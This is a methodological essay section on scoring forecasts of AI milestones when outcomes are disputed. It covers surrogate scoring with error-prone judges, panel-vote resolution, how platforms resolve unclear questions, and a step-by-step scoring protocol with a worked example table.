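Sometimes a judge gives only a yes or no, but the scorer knows how often such rulings are wrong. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for these errors. Let m be the share of real successes that the judge misses, and a the share of failures that the judge accepts as successes. S₁ is the forecast's score if the milestone was reached, and S₀ its score if it was not. The corrected score is:

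If the judge rules yes: [(1 − a)S₁ − mS₀] / (1 − a − m)

If the judge rules no: [(1 − m)S₀ − aS₁] / (1 − a − m)

Suppose the judge rules no on 20% of successes and yes on 10% of failures. The 24% forecast then scores 0.73 after a ruling of yes and −0.02 after a ruling of no. Both scores are off, since the forecast would score 0.58 for a known success and 0.06 for a known failure, but the errors cancel out on average. If AI reached the milestone, the judge rules yes 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × (−0.02) = 0.58. If AI did not reach it, the average is 0.06.

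The correction fails when m and a add up to 1, because the judge is then equally likely to say yes whether or not the milestone was reached. The formula divides by zero, and no other correction would work because the rulings contain no information. Near that point, the corrected scores are extremely noisy. With both error rates at 40%, the 24% forecast scores 1.62 after a yes and −0.98 after a no. Over 32 such forecasts, the judge's mistakes would typically move the average by more than 0.2, about as large as the Brier scores the method is meant to measure.

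Finding the judges' error rates is harder. A scorer could test the judges on milestones with known outcomes, but those are easier to judge, so the test would presumably underestimate how often judges make mistakes on disputed ones.

Liu and Chen instead infer the error rates from how often judges agree. If P is the share of milestones that AI really reached, and the judges err independently at the same rates, then:

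- One judge says yes with probability P(1 − m) + (1 − P)a.
- Two judges both say yes with probability P(1 − m)² + (1 − P)a².
- Three judges all say yes with probability P(1 − m)³ + (1 − P)a³.

A scorer can solve for P, m and a from the three observed frequencies. For instance, if P is 30%, m is 20% and a is 10%, the frequencies are 31%, 20% and 15%. The scorer also has to know whether more or less than half of the milestones were reached, since judges who were usually wrong could produce the same frequencies.

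Surrogate scores came close to the Brier scores calculated from the true outcomes in tests on sets of human judgements, including data from a forecasting competition. Replication Markets, a project in which people forecast whether scientific claims would hold up, adopted surrogate scoring because the truth about most claims was not available. *Replication Markets* (2020) also compares surrogate scores with true Brier scores for predictions about art prices.

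The method is poorly suited to AI milestones because it needs many items, and a list of 32 is too short to estimate three frequencies precisely. Judges' errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the judges all misread "given only" in the same way, they will agree, and their agreement will raise the method's estimate of their accuracy.

Some methods compare forecasters with each other instead of using judges. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five such methods on 14 sets of human forecasts. Averaging only the answers of the forecasters who scored best against their peers was more accurate than the existing methods they tried. Peer comparison can help find good forecasters before any outcome is known, but it can't show whether forecasters as a group expected AI progress to be slower than it was, because a mistake everyone shares doesn't affect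 how they compare with each other.

Measured outcomes such as benchmark scores can also contain errors. If the error is random and averages zero, it adds the same expected amount to everyone's squared error, so the expected ranking again does not change. Errors cause more trouble when forecasts are ranges. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains that, under a proper score, no forecast can do better on average than the distribution of the observations, including their errors. A forecaster whose range is right for AI's true ability will therefore score worse on average than one who widens the range to allow for measurement error. Organisers should tell forecasters whether they are predicting the ability or the published figure, especially for measures as uncertain as METR's longest time horizons.

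### Resolution by panel vote

When a milestone is too broad for a benchmark, organisers can let a panel vote on whether AI has reached it. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for some of its LEAP panel questions. In the first round, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality.

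On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 24% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose "rapid". Her expected share is:

0.24 × 85% + 0.76 × 20% = 36%

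The institute scores this question by squared error, so she should answer 36%. If it used absolute error, she should answer 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress, and nobody can work out that probability from her answer without knowing what she expects the panel to do.

Many panelists may not have answered the question as written. The descriptions took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The institute later corrected its report, but the correction can't show how each panelist interpreted the question.

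The institute's researchers chose this wording partly because a vote gives the question a definite outcome, so they can reward accuracy even if people still disagree in 2030 about what happened. The wording also encourages a stubborn panelist to report what others will think, and this was only one of 18 questions. A critic suggested instead asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for a forecast of the panel's verdict. Only the forecast of the verdict can be scored, but the other answer shows what the panelist believes.

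In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Panelists now give the probability of a yes/no event, which removes the confusion with vote shares, but they still have to allow for the panel's mistakes. If someone sees a 24% chance that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects a 90% chance of a majority agreeing if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't, the right answer is 37%.

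### What platforms do

Besides annulling unclear questions, some platforms resolve them to a probability. If a trader buys a share at 24 and the market resolves to 60%, the share pays 60 and the trader gains 36. A yes would have gained 76 and a no would have lost 24, which at a 60% chance of yes also averages to a gain of 36. A payout at 60% is therefore fair to a trader who cares only about average profit. But traders start to bet on the judge's opinion, as they did in the Manifold market on whether AI could out-forecast Metaculus.

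Other organisers refer hard cases to a committee. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council is a group of volunteers with technical expertise, set up to rule on questions from any forecasting project. Its founders had in mind cases like a forecast that AI would reach superhuman level at the board game Othello by learning only from games against itself. By 2020 the technology was probably good enough, but nobody had bothered to build the program. A committee can rule on whether somebody could have built it, which was the criterion in the 2016 survey's milestone questions. *Long list of AI questions* also leaves some outcomes to a council's best estimate, including whether AI generated the designs behind at least 15% of US patents.

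A committee that judges unclear outcomes works best when its members' opinions are easier to predict than to influence, and when forecasters expect the members to follow the evidence. Otherwise, forecasters will spend their time studying the members instead of AI progress.

### A protocol for disputed outcomes

The following steps combine the methods above for someone scoring a list of old forecasts.

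1. **Fix the readings before looking at the forecasts.** Write down the strict and lenient reading of each milestone, and decide whether a compound prediction counts as one item or several. A scorer who already knows the forecasts may drift towards the reading that favours one side.
2. **Date the evidence.** Decide by what date AI must have reached the milestone, and how long to wait for evidence about that date. *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19, because remote teaching and remote meetings became common only in 2020. Evidence published after the deadline can still count if it concerns what systems could do before it.
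3. **Annul only for missing data.** Keep a public list of the annulled items and the reasons, so that others can check whether annulment has removed mostly successes or mostly failures. If the original rules told forecasters that disputes would be annulled, follow those rules and report any other score separately.
4. **Record q.** Ask at least three judges who did not make the forecasts to write down their probabilities separately, before they discuss the case. Publish the average and the spread.
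5. **Score the forecasts.** Use the expected score as the main result. To test for bias, add up the values of q and compare the total with the sum of the forecast probabilities.
6. **Report the range.** Give the lowest and highest average score that any combination of rulings could produce, along with the strict and lenient counts of milestones reached.

In the 2016 survey, for example, three of the 32 milestones are in dispute: the Python code, the history essay and the Atari games. Suppose the judges are 60% sure of each and Levermore's other rulings stand. The table uses the interpolated probabilities for early 2023.

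| Treatment of the three items | Milestones reached | Milestones expected | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulled | 9 of 29 | 8.4 | 0.22 |
| Strict | 9 of 32 | 9.2 | 0.20 |
| Expected, with q at 60% | 10.8 of 32 | 9.2 | 0.23 |
| Lenient | 12 of 32 | 9.2 | 0.25 |

All three forecasts are below 50%, so here the strict and lenient scores are the ends of the range. The lenient count is nearly 3 above the expected number, which suggests that the researchers underestimated the pace of progress, but the count would typically vary by about 2 by chance. However the judges rule, the three disputes can't establish a bias across the whole survey. The rulings do affect how the researchers compare with a forecaster who answered 50% every time. The researchers lead by 0.05 on the strict reading and have no lead on the lenient one.
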